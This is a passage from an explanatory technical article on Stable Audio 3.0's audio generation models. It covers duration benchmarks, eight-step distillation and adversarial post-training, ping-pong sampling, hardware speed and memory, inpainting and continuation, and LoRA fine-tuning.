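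Medium can therefore generate up to six minutes of audio, but for a house track it has been shown to follow prompts well only up to around three minutes. A user who needs six minutes could generate a shorter track and extend it with the continuation feature, described in a later section, though the duration setting may have the same influence there.

### Sound effects at different lengths

For sound effects, Evans and colleagues used recordings from the BBC's sound library and made each generated clip the same length as the corresponding recording. They sorted the recordings into four overlapping sets by maximum length.

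| | Measure | Up to 5 s | Up to 10 s | Up to 30 s | Up to 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in the set | – | 393 | 1,537 | 5,406 | 10,491 |
| Small SFX | FAD | 0.395 | 0.367 | 0.335 | 0.293 |
| Medium | FAD | 0.369 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.266 |
| Large | FAD | 0.358 | 0.328 | 0.286 | 0.259 |
| Stable Audio Open | FAD | 0.501 | 0.452 | 0.364 | – |
| Small SFX | CLAP score | 0.351 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.322 |
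| Medium | CLAP score | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.321 |
| Large | CLAP score | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.322 |
| Stable Audio Open | CLAP score | 0.263 | 0.277 | 0.290 | – |

FAD improves steadily as the sounds get longer. Evans and colleagues suggest that this is because long recordings are mostly background sounds such as street noise and weather, which change slowly and vary less than short effects, so a model can match them more easily.

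The improvement may also come from the number of recordings in each test set. FAD tends to be too high for small collections, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out, and the set with the shortest recordings has only 393, while the set with the longest has 10,491. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if the models were equally good at every length. Stable Audio Open shows the same trend even though it always generates a full-length block, so the test sets are a more likely cause than variable-length generation. The music results don't have this problem, because they use the same 424 captions at every length.

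The new models' CLAP scores move in the opposite direction, falling as the sounds get longer. Evans and colleagues think this is because matching a prompt is harder over a longer period. The scores fall only slightly up to 30 seconds, and most of the drop comes in the last set, where Large goes from 0.361 to 0.322. About half of the recordings in that set last 30 seconds or less, so the scores for the longer ones alone are probably lower. Medium and Large can generate sound effects of up to 380 seconds, but Evans and colleagues tested only up to 120, so their results don't show how well longer sounds match their prompts.

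## How fifty generation steps became eight

The base model follows a curved path from noise to music, so it must move in small steps. Evans and colleagues put the usual number of steps at 50 to 100 and used 50 in their tests. Each step needs two predictions from the network. The standard models take eight steps with one prediction each, which cuts the predictions for a track from 100 to 8.

Two further stages of training made it possible to cut the steps from fifty to eight. The first, distillation warmup, teaches the network to jump straight to the end of the path, though the result is blurred. The second, adversarial post-training, restores the detail by comparing the network's output with real recordings. A single jump still gives poor results, so the software makes eight, using a method called ping-pong sampling.

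### Why the base model predicts everything twice

The second prediction is for classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. During flow-matching training, the software replaced the text and duration embeddings with zeros for one example in ten, so the network also learned to predict without a prompt. At generation time, the software asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

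$$v = v_{\varnothing} + s\,(v_c - v_{\varnothing}).$$

Here $v_c$ is the velocity predicted with the prompt, $v_{\varnothing}$ is the velocity predicted without it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 makes it 0.9. At a scale of 1, the formula reduces to $v_c$, so $v_{\varnothing}$ is unnecessary. Evans and colleagues ran the base models at a scale of 7.

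Guidance usually makes the output fit the prompt better, but it doubles the arithmetic. Very strong guidance can also make the results less varied.

### Distillation warmup

Distillation, which also produced SAME-S, trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Here both are the same size and start as copies of the base model. The teacher stays frozen while the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in fifteen.

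The teacher starts from random noise and generates a latent in 15 steps at a guidance scale of 5. It uses DPM++, a more accurate method than the simple subtraction described earlier, so it can manage with fewer steps. The software stores every intermediate state $x_t$ on the way, along with the finished latent $\hat{x}_0$. It then gives the student one of those states at random, and the student has to predict the endpoint directly. The student still outputs a velocity, which the software converts into an endpoint by following it all the way to $t = 0$. The loss is the squared error of that endpoint:

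$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \big(x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big) - \hat{x}_0 \right\rVert^2 .$$

This stage lasts 10,000 training steps. Running the teacher takes a lot of compute because each path requires 30 predictions with guidance, so the software reuses each set of paths for four training steps before making new ones.

The student's endpoints lack fine detail because training with squared error, as in flow matching, pushes predictions towards an average of the plausible answers. Evans and colleagues note that this blur can appear even though the teacher's path is fixed once the noise is chosen, which leaves each intermediate state with exactly one correct endpoint and no obvious alternatives to average.

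The earlier toy example, with recordings of −1 and +1, suggests a reason. A perfect teacher would take any positive noise value to +1 and any negative one to −1. Noise values of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical but have opposite endpoints, so the student would have to learn a sudden jump at zero. Neural networks tend to change their output gradually, so near zero the student will produce a value between −1 and +1, which matches neither recording. Real latents have hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the student would probably have to learn many such jumps.

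Other distillation methods teach the student to predict the endpoint indirectly. Consistency distillation, for example, only trains the student to give the same output at neighbouring points on the teacher's path. The output is fixed at the clean end by design, and training spreads the agreement back from there to pure noise. Evans and colleagues chose the direct method, although its endpoints are inaccurate where the teacher's path curves. These errors are acceptable because the warmup only has to provide a good starting point for the next stage.

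### Adversarial post-training

The next stage builds on the method that Novack and colleagues introduced with Stable Audio Open Small. That method used two losses, one relativistic and one contrastive, and no distillation. Stable Audio 3.0 adds the warmup before this stage and a third loss based on CLAP.

A discriminator replaces the teacher in this stage. The training of SAME also used a discriminator, but this one evaluates latents instead of waveforms. The network being trained, now called the generator, learns from real recordings, so its quality is no longer limited by the teacher's.

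Suppose the training example is a real house track with latent $x_0$. The software adds noise to it at some level $t$, and the generator estimates the clean latent in one jump, giving $\hat{x}_0$. The software then adds noise again, to both the original and the estimate:

$$x^{\text{real}} = (1 - t_D)\,x_0 + t_D\,\epsilon', \qquad x^{\text{fake}} = (1 - t_D)\,\hat{x}_0 + t_D\,\epsilon' .$$

The discriminator scores each of these for realism. It also receives $t_D$, the prompt and the duration.

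The discriminator began as a copy of the base model, which has only ever processed noisy latents, so adding noise before scoring lets it use the base model's knowledge of music from the start. The noise level $t_D$ also controls what the discriminator can judge. A high $t_D$ leaves only the broad layout of the track, while a low one exposes the detail. Training draws $t_D$ independently of $t$, so the generator gets both kinds of feedback whatever task it had. Both versions get the same noise $\epsilon'$, so that a difference in their scores comes from the music rather than the noise.

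A small convolutional network takes the output of the discriminator's fourteenth transformer block and scores each latent vector separately. A clumsy transition in one bar can therefore lower the score at that point without affecting the scores for the rest of the track.

#### The relativistic loss

Older adversarial methods ask the discriminator whether a single example is real. The relativistic version asks which of two examples is more real. With $D$ as the discriminator's score, the generator's loss has the same form as SAME's adversarial loss, and the discriminator's loss reverses the comparison:

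$$\mathcal{L}_R^{(G)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{D(x^{\text{real}}) - D(x^{\text{fake}})}\right)\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R^{(D)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(D(x^{\text{real}}) - D(x^{\text{fake}})\right)}\right)\right].$$

If the real track scores 2.0 and the generated one 0.5, the generator's loss is 1.70 and the discriminator's is 0.20. If the generator improves until its version scores 3.0, the losses become 0.31 and 1.31. The function $\log(1 + e^x)$, known as softplus, is nearly flat for large negative values, so a network that is already far ahead can barely lower its loss further, while the one that is behind gets a large gradient.

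This loss corrects the blur because a competent discriminator gives a blurred average a low score. Pairing by prompt makes the comparison harder and more useful. With random pairs, the discriminator might compare a generated house track with a real door slam, and could tell them apart without learning anything about quality.

#### The contrastive loss

A discriminator trained only on realism could ignore the prompt. It can often distinguish real audio from generated audio by superficial features such as the high frequencies, and a generator trained against it would learn to produce convincing audio that depends little on the prompt.

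The contrastive loss prevents this by giving the discriminator a second task. The software takes a batch of real recordings and shifts their prompts along, so that the house track might get the description of a string quartet. The discriminator has to score the correct pairing higher:

$$\mathcal{L}_C^{(D)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(D(x \mid c_{\text{correct}}) - D(x \mid c_{\text{shuffled}})\right)}\right)\right].$$

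Only the discriminator trains on this loss. The generator benefits indirectly, because it now trains against a discriminator that takes the prompt into account.

#### The CLAP loss

The generator also gets direct feedback on the prompt. A frozen CLAP model converts the generated latent and the prompt into embeddings of length 1, and the loss depends on the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLAP}}^{(G)} = 2\arcsin^2\!\left(\frac{\lVert e_{\text{text}} - e_{\text{audio}} \rVert}{2}\right).$$

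Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the CLAP loss simplifies to $\theta^2/2$. Its slope is $\theta$, so the push towards the prompt grows in proportion to the error. The more obvious choice, $1 - \cos\theta$, has a slope of $\sin\theta$, which falls to zero when the embeddings point in opposite directions. At 150 degrees its slope is 0.5, while that of the CLAP loss is 2.6. The difference matters most early in training, when the output may be far from the prompt.

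Evans and colleagues use the CLAP loss to prevent mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which the generator keeps producing a few outputs that fool the discriminator. A generator that gave the same track for every prompt would have a high CLAP loss on most prompts.

The CLAP model takes SAME latents directly as input because decoding them into a waveform at every training step would be slow. Evans and colleagues don't report how well the CLAP model works.

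Training alternates between the generator, which minimises the sum of the relativistic and CLAP losses, and the discriminator, which minimises the sum of the relativistic and contrastive losses. The finished model uses a running average of the generator's weights, which smooths out fluctuations from the adversarial training.

Evans and colleagues criticise many distillation methods for keeping two or three full models in memory during training. Their own last stage also needs considerable memory, since it uses the generator, much of a second transformer for the discriminator, and the CLAP model. Its clearer advantage is that it trains on real recordings. They publish no results for the warmup alone or for post-training with one of the losses removed, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

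### Ping-pong sampling

The post-trained model can turn pure noise into a track in one jump. That jump is hard, though, because the network has to settle everything at once. Ping-pong sampling divides the work. The model estimates the clean latent, the software adds fresh noise at a slightly lower level, and the model estimates again from the result. If $t_{i+1}$ is the next noise level and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the fresh noise, the next input is

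$$x_{t_{i+1}} = (1 - t_{i+1})\,\hat{x}_0 + t_{i+1}\,\epsilon_{\text{new}} .$$

The base model's steps, by contrast, move a little way along the predicted direction and keep the original noise throughout. If an early step goes slightly wrong, the next one starts from the wrong place, and nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

In ping-pong sampling, fresh noise covers most of an early estimate, including most of its mistakes. Only features strong enough to show through the noise affect the next estimate, and the model works out the rest again. The new input also has the form the model trained on, a clean latent mixed with random noise, except that the latent is now an imperfect estimate.

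Later estimates cannot always correct earlier mistakes. A broad feature such as a steady beat extends over thousands of numbers and can survive heavy noise, so if the first estimates have the wrong tempo, the later ones may keep it. Mistakes in the last estimates also have little or no chance of being corrected.

#### The eight noise levels

The software chooses the noise levels using the log signal-to-noise ratio (log-SNR), the logarithm of how strong the clean latent is relative to the noise:

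$$\lambda = \log\frac{1 - t}{t}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda}} .$$

It places nine points at equal distances from −6.2 to 2.0, which makes them 1.025 apart, and converts each to a noise level.

| Point | Log-SNR | Noise level $t$ | Share of clean latent in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.200 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −5.175 | 0.994 | 0.6% |
| 3 | −4.150 | 0.984 | 1.6% |
| 4 | −3.125 | 0.958 | 4.2% |
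| 5 | −2.100 | 0.891 | 10.9% |
| 6 | −1.075 | 0.746 | 25.4% |
| 7 | −0.050 | 0.512 | 48.8% |
| 8 | 0.975 | 0.274 | 72.6% |
| 9 | 2.000 | 0.119 | 88.1% |

Each step multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by about 2.8. The model makes one estimate at each of the first eight noise levels, and the ninth level marks the end of the last step. The software presumably keeps the eighth estimate unchanged, because adding noise at a level of 0.119 would spoil the finished track.

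The model makes five of its eight estimates at noise levels of about 0.89 or more. If the levels were evenly spaced in $t$, starting at 1, only the first would be that high. Most of the estimates therefore come while the track's overall shape is still open. Evans and colleagues justify this schedule with earlier research suggesting that what people perceive is spread roughly evenly along the log-SNR scale.

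Stability AI says that eight steps gave a good balance between speed and quality, but it published results only for one and eight. Those results don't show whether four steps would be nearly as good or sixteen noticeably better.

### Generating without guidance

The post-trained models need only one prediction per step because training already built in the effect of guidance. During the warmup, the student learned to reproduce endpoints that its teacher had reached with a guidance scale of 5, so it learned to produce the exaggerated result directly. The CLAP loss then strengthened the link between the output and the prompt. Stability AI's sample code for Medium therefore sets the guidance scale to 1.

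Users can still turn guidance on. *SeasonAudio*, an independent library for running the models in .NET applications, suggests raising the scale when the output follows the prompt too loosely, and its examples use 1.5 and 2. Using guidance brings back the second prediction at each step. Evans and colleagues don't test whether it helps a post-trained model.

Working without guidance also has a minor drawback in the library. A negative prompt, which lists things the user doesn't want, normally replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. At a scale of 1, the term containing that prompt disappears, so *SeasonAudio* ignores the negative prompt unless the user changes the scale.

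### Results at one, eight and fifty steps

Evans and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models on two-minute music from the Song Describer captions and on sound effects of up to two minutes from the BBC library. Times are for 120 seconds of audio on an H200. In the rows for Small, the sound-effect results come from Small SFX.

| Model | Version | Steps | Time | Music FAD | Music CLAP score | Effects FAD | Effects CLAP score |
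|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Base | 50 | 2.89 s | 0.162 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 0.284 |
| Small | Post-trained | 1 | 0.09 s | 0.439 | 0.300 | 0.626 | 0.228 |
| Small | Post-trained | 8 | 0.45 s | 0.145 | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.322 |
| Medium | Base | 50 | 3.87 s | 0.143 | 0.352 | 0.312 | 0.298 |
| Medium | Post-trained | 1 | 0.27 s | 0.258 | 0.355 | 0.596 | 0.186 |
| Medium | Post-trained | 8 | 0.78 s | 0.107 | 0.390 | 0.266 | 0.321 |
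| Large | Base | 50 | 3.90 s | 0.116 | 0.355 | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| Large | Post-trained | 1 | 0.28 s | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.604 | 0.188 |
| Large | Post-trained | 8 | 0.81 s | 0.101 | 0.393 | 0.259 | 0.322 |

With eight steps, every post-trained model beats its base model on both measures, for both music and sound effects. Large makes two minutes of music in 0.81 seconds instead of 3.90, and its FAD improves from 0.116 to 0.101. Medium improves the most on music, where its FAD falls by a quarter. Speeding up a diffusion model usually lowers quality somewhat, so it is unusual for speed and quality to improve together.

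Generating in one step is much worse, with Large's FAD for music rising to 0.273, more than twice the base model's. For sound effects, the one-step FAD is about twice the base model's at all three sizes, and the outputs follow their prompts less closely. Medium's one-step music tracks, however, fit their prompts as well as the base model's by CLAP score (0.355 against 0.352), although their FAD is far worse. The CLAP loss may explain this, since it rewards one-step outputs for matching the prompt.

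The gains in CLAP score should be discounted somewhat, because post-training rewarded a similar measure. The listening test included only the post-trained versions of Stable Audio 3.0, so there is no evidence from listeners that they sound better than the base models.

The base models' settings may also have put them at a disadvantage. Evans and colleagues ran them with the simplest solver and a guidance scale of 7, while the teacher in the warmup used a better solver and a scale of 5. Strong guidance can reduce variety, which worsens FAD scores. Better settings might have narrowed the gap in quality or let a base model use fewer than 50 steps, but it would still have been slower than eight steps without guidance.

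The other open question is how much tracks generated from the same prompt vary, which Evans and colleagues don't measure. FAD would detect a generator that produced one track for every prompt, but it could miss one that gives much the same result each time a prompt is repeated, because a set of tracks made from hundreds of different prompts would still look varied. A musician who generates ten versions of the house track to choose from would notice the lack of variety.

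#### Where the time goes

The number of steps falls by a factor of 6.25, but Large becomes only 4.8 times faster because it also spends time outside the transformer, mainly on decoding. Comparing Large's times for one and eight steps gives about 0.08 seconds per step and 0.2 seconds for everything else.

The base model takes nearly the same 0.07 to 0.08 seconds per step, even though each of its steps needs two predictions. An H200 can evidently process both together almost as fast as a single prediction, because generating one track leaves much of its capacity unused. Dropping guidance therefore saves little time on such a machine. On a laptop processor, which has no such spare capacity, the second prediction would probably almost double the transformer's time.

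### Speed and memory by device

Evans and colleagues timed the models on just two machines, an Nvidia H200 server GPU and a MacBook Pro M4 laptop. All the times below are for eight steps. The memory figures are peaks measured on the H200 and include those for shorter sounds listed in their README.

| Model | Audio length | H200 | H200 with TensorRT | MacBook, CPU only | MacBook, CoreML | Peak memory |
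|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 s | 0.41 s | 0.017 s | 0.70 s | 0.23 s | 1.69 GB |
| Small | 30 s | 0.46 s | 0.022 s | 1.72 s | 0.63 s | 1.89 GB |
| Small | 120 s | 0.45 s | 0.044 s | 5.92 s | 3.09 s | 2.40 GB |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.60 s | 0.02 s | – | – | 5.07 GB |
| Medium | 30 s | 0.65 s | 0.05 s | – | – | 5.49 GB |
| Medium | 120 s | 0.78 s | 0.13 s | – | – | 6.49 GB |
| Medium | 380 s | 1.31 s | 0.43 s | – | – | 6.52 GB |
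| Large | 5 s | 0.63 s | 0.03 s | – | – | – |
| Large | 30 s | 0.69 s | 0.07 s | – | – | 8.01 GB |
| Large | 120 s | 0.81 s | 0.19 s | – | – | 9.01 GB |
| Large | 380 s | 1.80 s | 0.63 s | – | – | 9.04 GB |

Medium and Large can both generate more than six minutes of audio in under two seconds on an H200, as Stability AI claims, even without TensorRT. TensorRT makes generation about ten times faster for short audio, where overhead dominates, but only about three times faster at 380 seconds. Evans and colleagues give the tenfold figure for most configurations. One possible reason for the smaller gain on long audio is that TensorRT can't handle the sliding-window attention in SAME-L, so the decoder for Medium and Large has to run on other software.

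#### On a laptop

On the MacBook's processor alone, Small generates two minutes of music in 5.92 seconds, about 20 times faster than the music plays. With CoreML, Apple's software for running trained models, it can also use the graphics processor and neural engine, which cuts the time to 3.09 seconds. For ordinary users, these are the most useful speed figures in the technical report, since few people have access to an H200.

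On the laptop's processor, the time depends almost entirely on the amount of audio. A 120-second request has 3.5 times as many latent vectors as a 30-second one, counting the added silence, and takes 3.4 times as long. Trimming the silence should therefore save noticeable time on short sounds. *SeasonAudio* recommends adding at most about one second of silence, instead of six, to many effects that last three to seven seconds, because it finds the output more stable. For a five-second sound, cutting the silence to one second would shorten the sequence from 119 vectors to 65.

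Evans and colleagues give no laptop times for Medium, but it runs on Apple computers using Stability AI's software for Apple's MLX framework. aufklarer's *Stable-Audio-3-DiT-Medium-MLX-8bit*, a version for that software, stores the transformer at 8 bits per number, which reduces the transformer's file to about 1 GB. This makes the download smaller but doesn't reduce the memory needed to run it, because the software expands the weights to 16 bits when it loads them. The version's page lists no speeds.

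#### On a consumer graphics card

The evidence for running the models on consumer graphics cards covers only memory use. Medium's peak of about 6.5 GB should fit on a card with 8 GB, such as the RTX 4060, and Small's 2.4 GB fits on almost any recent card. *Stable Audio 3, explained in 5 figures* lists three consumer cards and then immediately says that Medium makes six minutes of audio in a few seconds. That speed is plausible on those cards, but the technical report has no timings for them.

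The memory figures also depend on settings that users might not have. maxgraf's *SA3 Variations* lists Medium's original file, with 32 bits per number, at 9.22 GB and a 16-bit copy at 4.3 GB, so a peak of 6.5 GB requires weights at 16 bits or less. maxgraf reports a perfect correlation between the two files' outputs over three tests, but the application had already converted the original weights to 16 bits when loading them. The tests therefore show that the smaller file is a faithful copy, but they don't establish that 16 bits are as good as 32.

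One reason to doubt this is that aufklarer keeps SAME at 32 bits, because the model's differential attention fails at 16 bits on Apple's software. Differential attention subtracts one result from another, and when the two are nearly equal, the rounding errors can be as large as the difference.

For the 380-second figure, the software probably decoded the audio in pieces, although the README describes the measurements as unchunked. Medium's peak memory use rises by 1 GB between 30 and 120 seconds, but by only 0.03 GB between 120 and 380. At the earlier rate, it would exceed 9 GB at full length, too much for an 8 GB card. According to the README, decoding in pieces reduces the peak at 120 seconds from 6.49 GB to about 5.14 GB, so it is worth turning on with an 8 GB card.

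Besides enough memory, Medium's standard software needs FlashAttention 2, a library that computes attention efficiently on Nvidia GPUs. If the library is missing or badly installed, Medium can produce a static glitch instead of music.

#### On a phone

Stability AI promotes Small SFX for phones but gives no phone timings, and Evans and colleagues tested no phones. *SeasonAudio* can use Android's interface for speeding up neural networks, but it lists no speeds either. Developers have run the full process on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. This shows that the models can run on modest hardware, but not that they run fast enough on a phone to be pleasant to use.

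The best measured evidence is still the phone test of Stable Audio Open Small, which took about 7 seconds per clip. Small SFX has a transformer about a third larger, but SAME gives it fewer vectors to process for an 11-second sound, 184 instead of 256, even with six seconds of silence included. These differences roughly cancel out, so an 11-second sound should take a similar time if developers optimise the new model as thoroughly. Two minutes of music from Small would need about seven times as much computation, so it might take around a minute. This estimate ignores the decoder, which has a completely different design.

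That optimisation takes some effort. Google's *Accelerating on-device AI* describes work with Arm in 2026 to run audio generation on phone processors, still using Stable Audio Open Small. Storing a model's weights at lower precision makes it smaller and faster, but Google found that doing this to all the weights without care severely damaged the sound. Stable Audio 3.0 may be at least as sensitive, given the problems with SAME at 16 bits. However, aufklarer blames those problems on differential attention, which the transformer in the Small models doesn't use.

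## Editing audio and fine-tuning the models

All four models can also edit existing audio. Inpainting replaces part of a recording and keeps the rest, and continuation extends a recording past its end. For both, the diffusion transformer receives the audio to keep and a mask marking where to generate new audio.

### How inpainting works

Suppose a musician has a two-minute house track and wants to replace seconds 60 to 70 with a drum fill. SAME's encoder turns the track into 1,292 latent vectors, of which about 108 cover those ten seconds. A mask has one number for each vector, 0 for those to replace and 1 for the rest. Multiplying the vectors by the mask sets the old passage to zero.

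The software then attaches the mask value to each vector, which makes 257 numbers per position. In every transformer block, a small two-layer network converts them to the model's internal width (1,536 in Medium), and the block adds the result to what it has computed for that position so far. Generation still starts from noise, but self-attention lets the 108 new positions use the music before and after them, so the fill can match its tempo and key.

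The last layer of each small network starts at zero, so the added signal has no effect at first. Evans and colleagues chose this design because it lets developers add inpainting to a model that already generates audio without disrupting what it has learned.

Each vector covers 93 milliseconds and a beat of the house track lasts 484 milliseconds, so the edges of the mask can't always fall exactly on a beat.

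The models learned inpainting and ordinary generation together. For 80 per cent of the flow-matching examples, the mask was all zeros, which amounts to generating from text alone. Another 10 per cent had between one and ten random segments missing, and the last 10 per cent kept a random opening and hid everything after it. The loss has separate averages for the new and kept positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{gen}}} \sum_{i:\,m_i=0} \left\lVert \hat{v}_i - (\epsilon - x_0)_i \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N_{\text{ctx}}} \sum_{j:\,m_j=1} \left\lVert \hat{v}_j - (\epsilon - x_0)_j \right\rVert^2 .$$

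Here $m$ is the mask, $\hat{v}$ is the predicted velocity, and $N_{\text{gen}}$ and $N_{\text{ctx}}$ are the numbers of new and kept vectors. The kept positions are easy to predict because the network receives both the clean and noisy latents there, and the correct velocity is $(x_t - x_0)/t$. In the house track, they make up 92 per cent of the vectors, so a single average would mostly reflect these easy positions. Averaging the two groups separately gives the 108 new vectors the same total weight as the 1,184 kept ones.

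During adversarial post-training, the discriminator also receives the mask and the kept audio, so it can penalise a passage that doesn't fit its surroundings.

In Evans and colleagues' code, the user edits a recording by giving the start and end times of the region to replace, or lists of times to replace several regions at once. To continue a recording, the user sets the start to the point where the recording ends and asks for a longer duration. An audio-to-audio mode restyles a whole recording according to a prompt such as "bossa nova bassline". This mode uses no mask. Its noise level, 0.9 in the example, presumably controls how much of the original the software covers with noise before generation starts.

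### How well the edits work

Evans and colleagues tested three kinds of edit on two-minute music from the Song Describer Dataset and on 5,088 BBC sound effects lasting between 30 seconds and two minutes:

- In single edits, the model replaced one random region covering 2 to 20 per cent of the recording, and at least one second.
- In double edits, it replaced two such regions at least six seconds apart.
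- In continuation, it kept an opening of between five seconds and 20 per cent of the recording and generated the rest.

All the models filled the same regions. In the results below, the prompt score is the CLAP score of the new part, and similarity to the original compares the CLAP embeddings of the new part and the audio it replaced. The sound-effect results in the Small column come from Small SFX.

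| Test | Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, single edit | FAD, whole recording | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| | FAD, new part | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| | Prompt score | 0.271 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| | Similarity to original | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Music, continuation | FAD, whole recording | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| | FAD, new part | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| | Prompt score | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
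| | Similarity to original | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.667 |
| Effects, single edit | FAD, whole recording | 0.170 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| | FAD, new part | 0.119 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| | Prompt score | 0.196 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| | Similarity to original | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| Effects, continuation | FAD, whole recording | 0.208 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| | FAD, new part | 0.214 | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| | Prompt score | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.311 |
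| | Similarity to original | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.546 |

Medium and Large are about equally good at single edits, and Small is clearly worse, with twice their FAD for music. In informal listening, Evans and colleagues also found that Small makes rougher joins between old and new audio. They cite as further evidence that Small's FAD is worse for the whole recording than for the new part alone. They attribute the rougher joins to Small's smaller transformer and its lighter autoencoder, SAME-S.

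That evidence is weak. A double edit has twice as many joins as a single edit, yet in music both had the same FAD for the whole recording, to three decimal places, for all three models. A more likely cause is that the whole recording, including the kept audio, passes through SAME, and SAME-S reproduces sound less accurately than SAME-L. Small's joins may well be rough, but the listening is better evidence of that than the scores.

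After repeated edits, the squeaks described earlier can build up in the kept audio. Pasting only the new ten seconds into the original file would avoid this.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt in these tests described the original recording, so the models were in effect restoring a missing passage. A musician who replaces ten seconds usually wants something different from the original. The tests don't measure how well the models follow a new request, such as adding a drum fill to a passage that had none, and Evans and colleagues ran no formal listening test of edits.

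### Why continuation is harder

For music, Medium's FAD for the whole recording worsens from 0.046 for single edits to 0.074 for continuation. A single edit leaves at least 80 per cent of the track in place and has to match the music at both ends. In continuation, the model has at most 24 seconds of a two-minute track to work from and no later music to match, so the music can drift. This also explains why the new part now scores worse than the whole recording.

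The lower similarity to the original matters less, because a good continuation doesn't have to resemble what the composer wrote next. The prompt score rises from 0.289 to 0.400 for Medium. One likely reason is that the caption describes a whole track, and a minute and a half of music can match it better than a few seconds can.

The models' usual order reverses when they continue sound effects. Large has a worse FAD than Medium (0.195 against 0.172), and Small SFX scores best and Large worst on both CLAP measures. Evans and colleagues give no reason. Small SFX may benefit from a final stage of training on sound effects alone, but that can't explain the gap between Medium and Large, which trained on the same data. The downloadable Medium therefore looks like a better choice than the closed Large for extending a sound effect.

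When Cai extended guqin music in stages, each generated clip ended in about half a second of silence. When Cai used the end of one clip as the start of the next, the model treated the silence as part of the music and added two more seconds of it at every join. Each stage also came out slightly louder than the last, and after six stages up to 10 per cent of the samples were distorted. Trimming the silence and fixing the volume solved both problems and produced a piece of three and a half minutes. But the listener rejected one of two chains made with these fixes because the music suddenly broke down after 82 seconds.

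Extending a track in stages could help with the problem that 380-second tracks often don't match their prompts. Extending a three-minute house track to full length in one request would still give the model a duration of 380 seconds, which tends to make the output sound like ambient music. Cai's stages were 48 seconds each, including 15 seconds of earlier music, so the duration stayed short. The drawback is that the model receives only those 15 seconds of earlier music at each stage, so it can't bring back a melody from the opening.

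The prompt may have little influence on a continuation. When Cai gave the model mood tags that contradicted the piece, the listener rated the results 4.0 out of 5, the same as with matching tags. Cai concludes that the ten-second opening already determines the key, register and texture. This is weak evidence, because the test used only one listener and nine clips per condition, and it measured overall quality.

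### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material, such as a musician's own recordings. Changing all 1.4 billion parameters of Medium's transformer takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them frozen and trains a small addition. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx ,$$

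in the notation of *AuRA* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to understand audio. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The number $r$ is called the rank.

A layer in Medium that takes 1,536 numbers and produces 1,536 has $1{,}536 \times 1{,}536 = 2{,}359{,}296$ weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have $2 \times 16 \times 1{,}536 = 49{,}152$, about 2 per cent as many. The change to the layer can then act in only 16 independent directions, which is often enough to move a model towards a style but not to teach it music from scratch.

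Cai used a variant called DoRA, which also learns a scale $g$ for each row of the matrix:

$$W' = g \odot \frac{W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA}{\left\lVert W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA \right\rVert_{\text{row}}} .$$

The division sets every row to length 1, and $g$ then gives it a new length, so the low-rank part only has to change the rows' directions. DoRA adds another 1,536 parameters for the layer described above.

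Stability AI had not published instructions for LoRA training before. Its announcement says the instructions come with the weights of Small and Medium. The company also offers customers with an enterprise licence direct help with fine-tuning. The repository includes code for training LoRAs and for encoding the recordings in advance, so that SAME doesn't have to process them again at every training step. Users can load several LoRAs at once and adjust their strength when generating.

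Stability AI released separate base models of Small, Small SFX and Medium for fine-tuning. Users usually train a LoRA on a base model and then attach it to the post-trained version, which works because the two have the same layers. Training the post-trained model directly with flow matching would probably undo some of the training that lets it generate in eight steps.

Cai's results support the recipe. With the same adapter, which was trained on the base model, the post-trained model averaged 3.56 out of 5, while the base model averaged 2.70 with 50 steps.

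Users without a suitable graphics card can pay for training online. The company fal, which runs AI models for developers, charges $3 for 1,000 training steps and says a typical run takes 500 to 2,000. The user uploads audio clips, each with a text file describing it, and gets back a small file to use with the model, by default a rank-16 DoRA.

### What people have built

For the guqin project, Cai screened a private collection of 638 recordings, kept 412 solo performances (42.5 hours) and trained the final adapter on 370 of them. The adapter had 21.6 million parameters, about 1.5 per cent as many as Medium's transformer. Training took 13 hours on a single RTX 5070 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The same card generated 35 seconds of music in 4.1 seconds.

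The finished adapter scored 3.88 out of 5 for continuing eight pieces it had not trained on and 4.60 for music generated from five written scenes. In an earlier round, adding mood tags to the captions in the training data raised the score for generating music from text alone from 2.0 to 3.8.

These ratings come from one expert listener, whose scores changed by 0.8 points on average when rating the same clips again. None of the differences between versions is statistically significant. The results are better evidence that Medium can learn an unfamiliar instrument than that any one setting is best. For instance, when Cai gave continuation 60 per cent of the training examples instead of the default 10, the first comparison slightly favoured the default.

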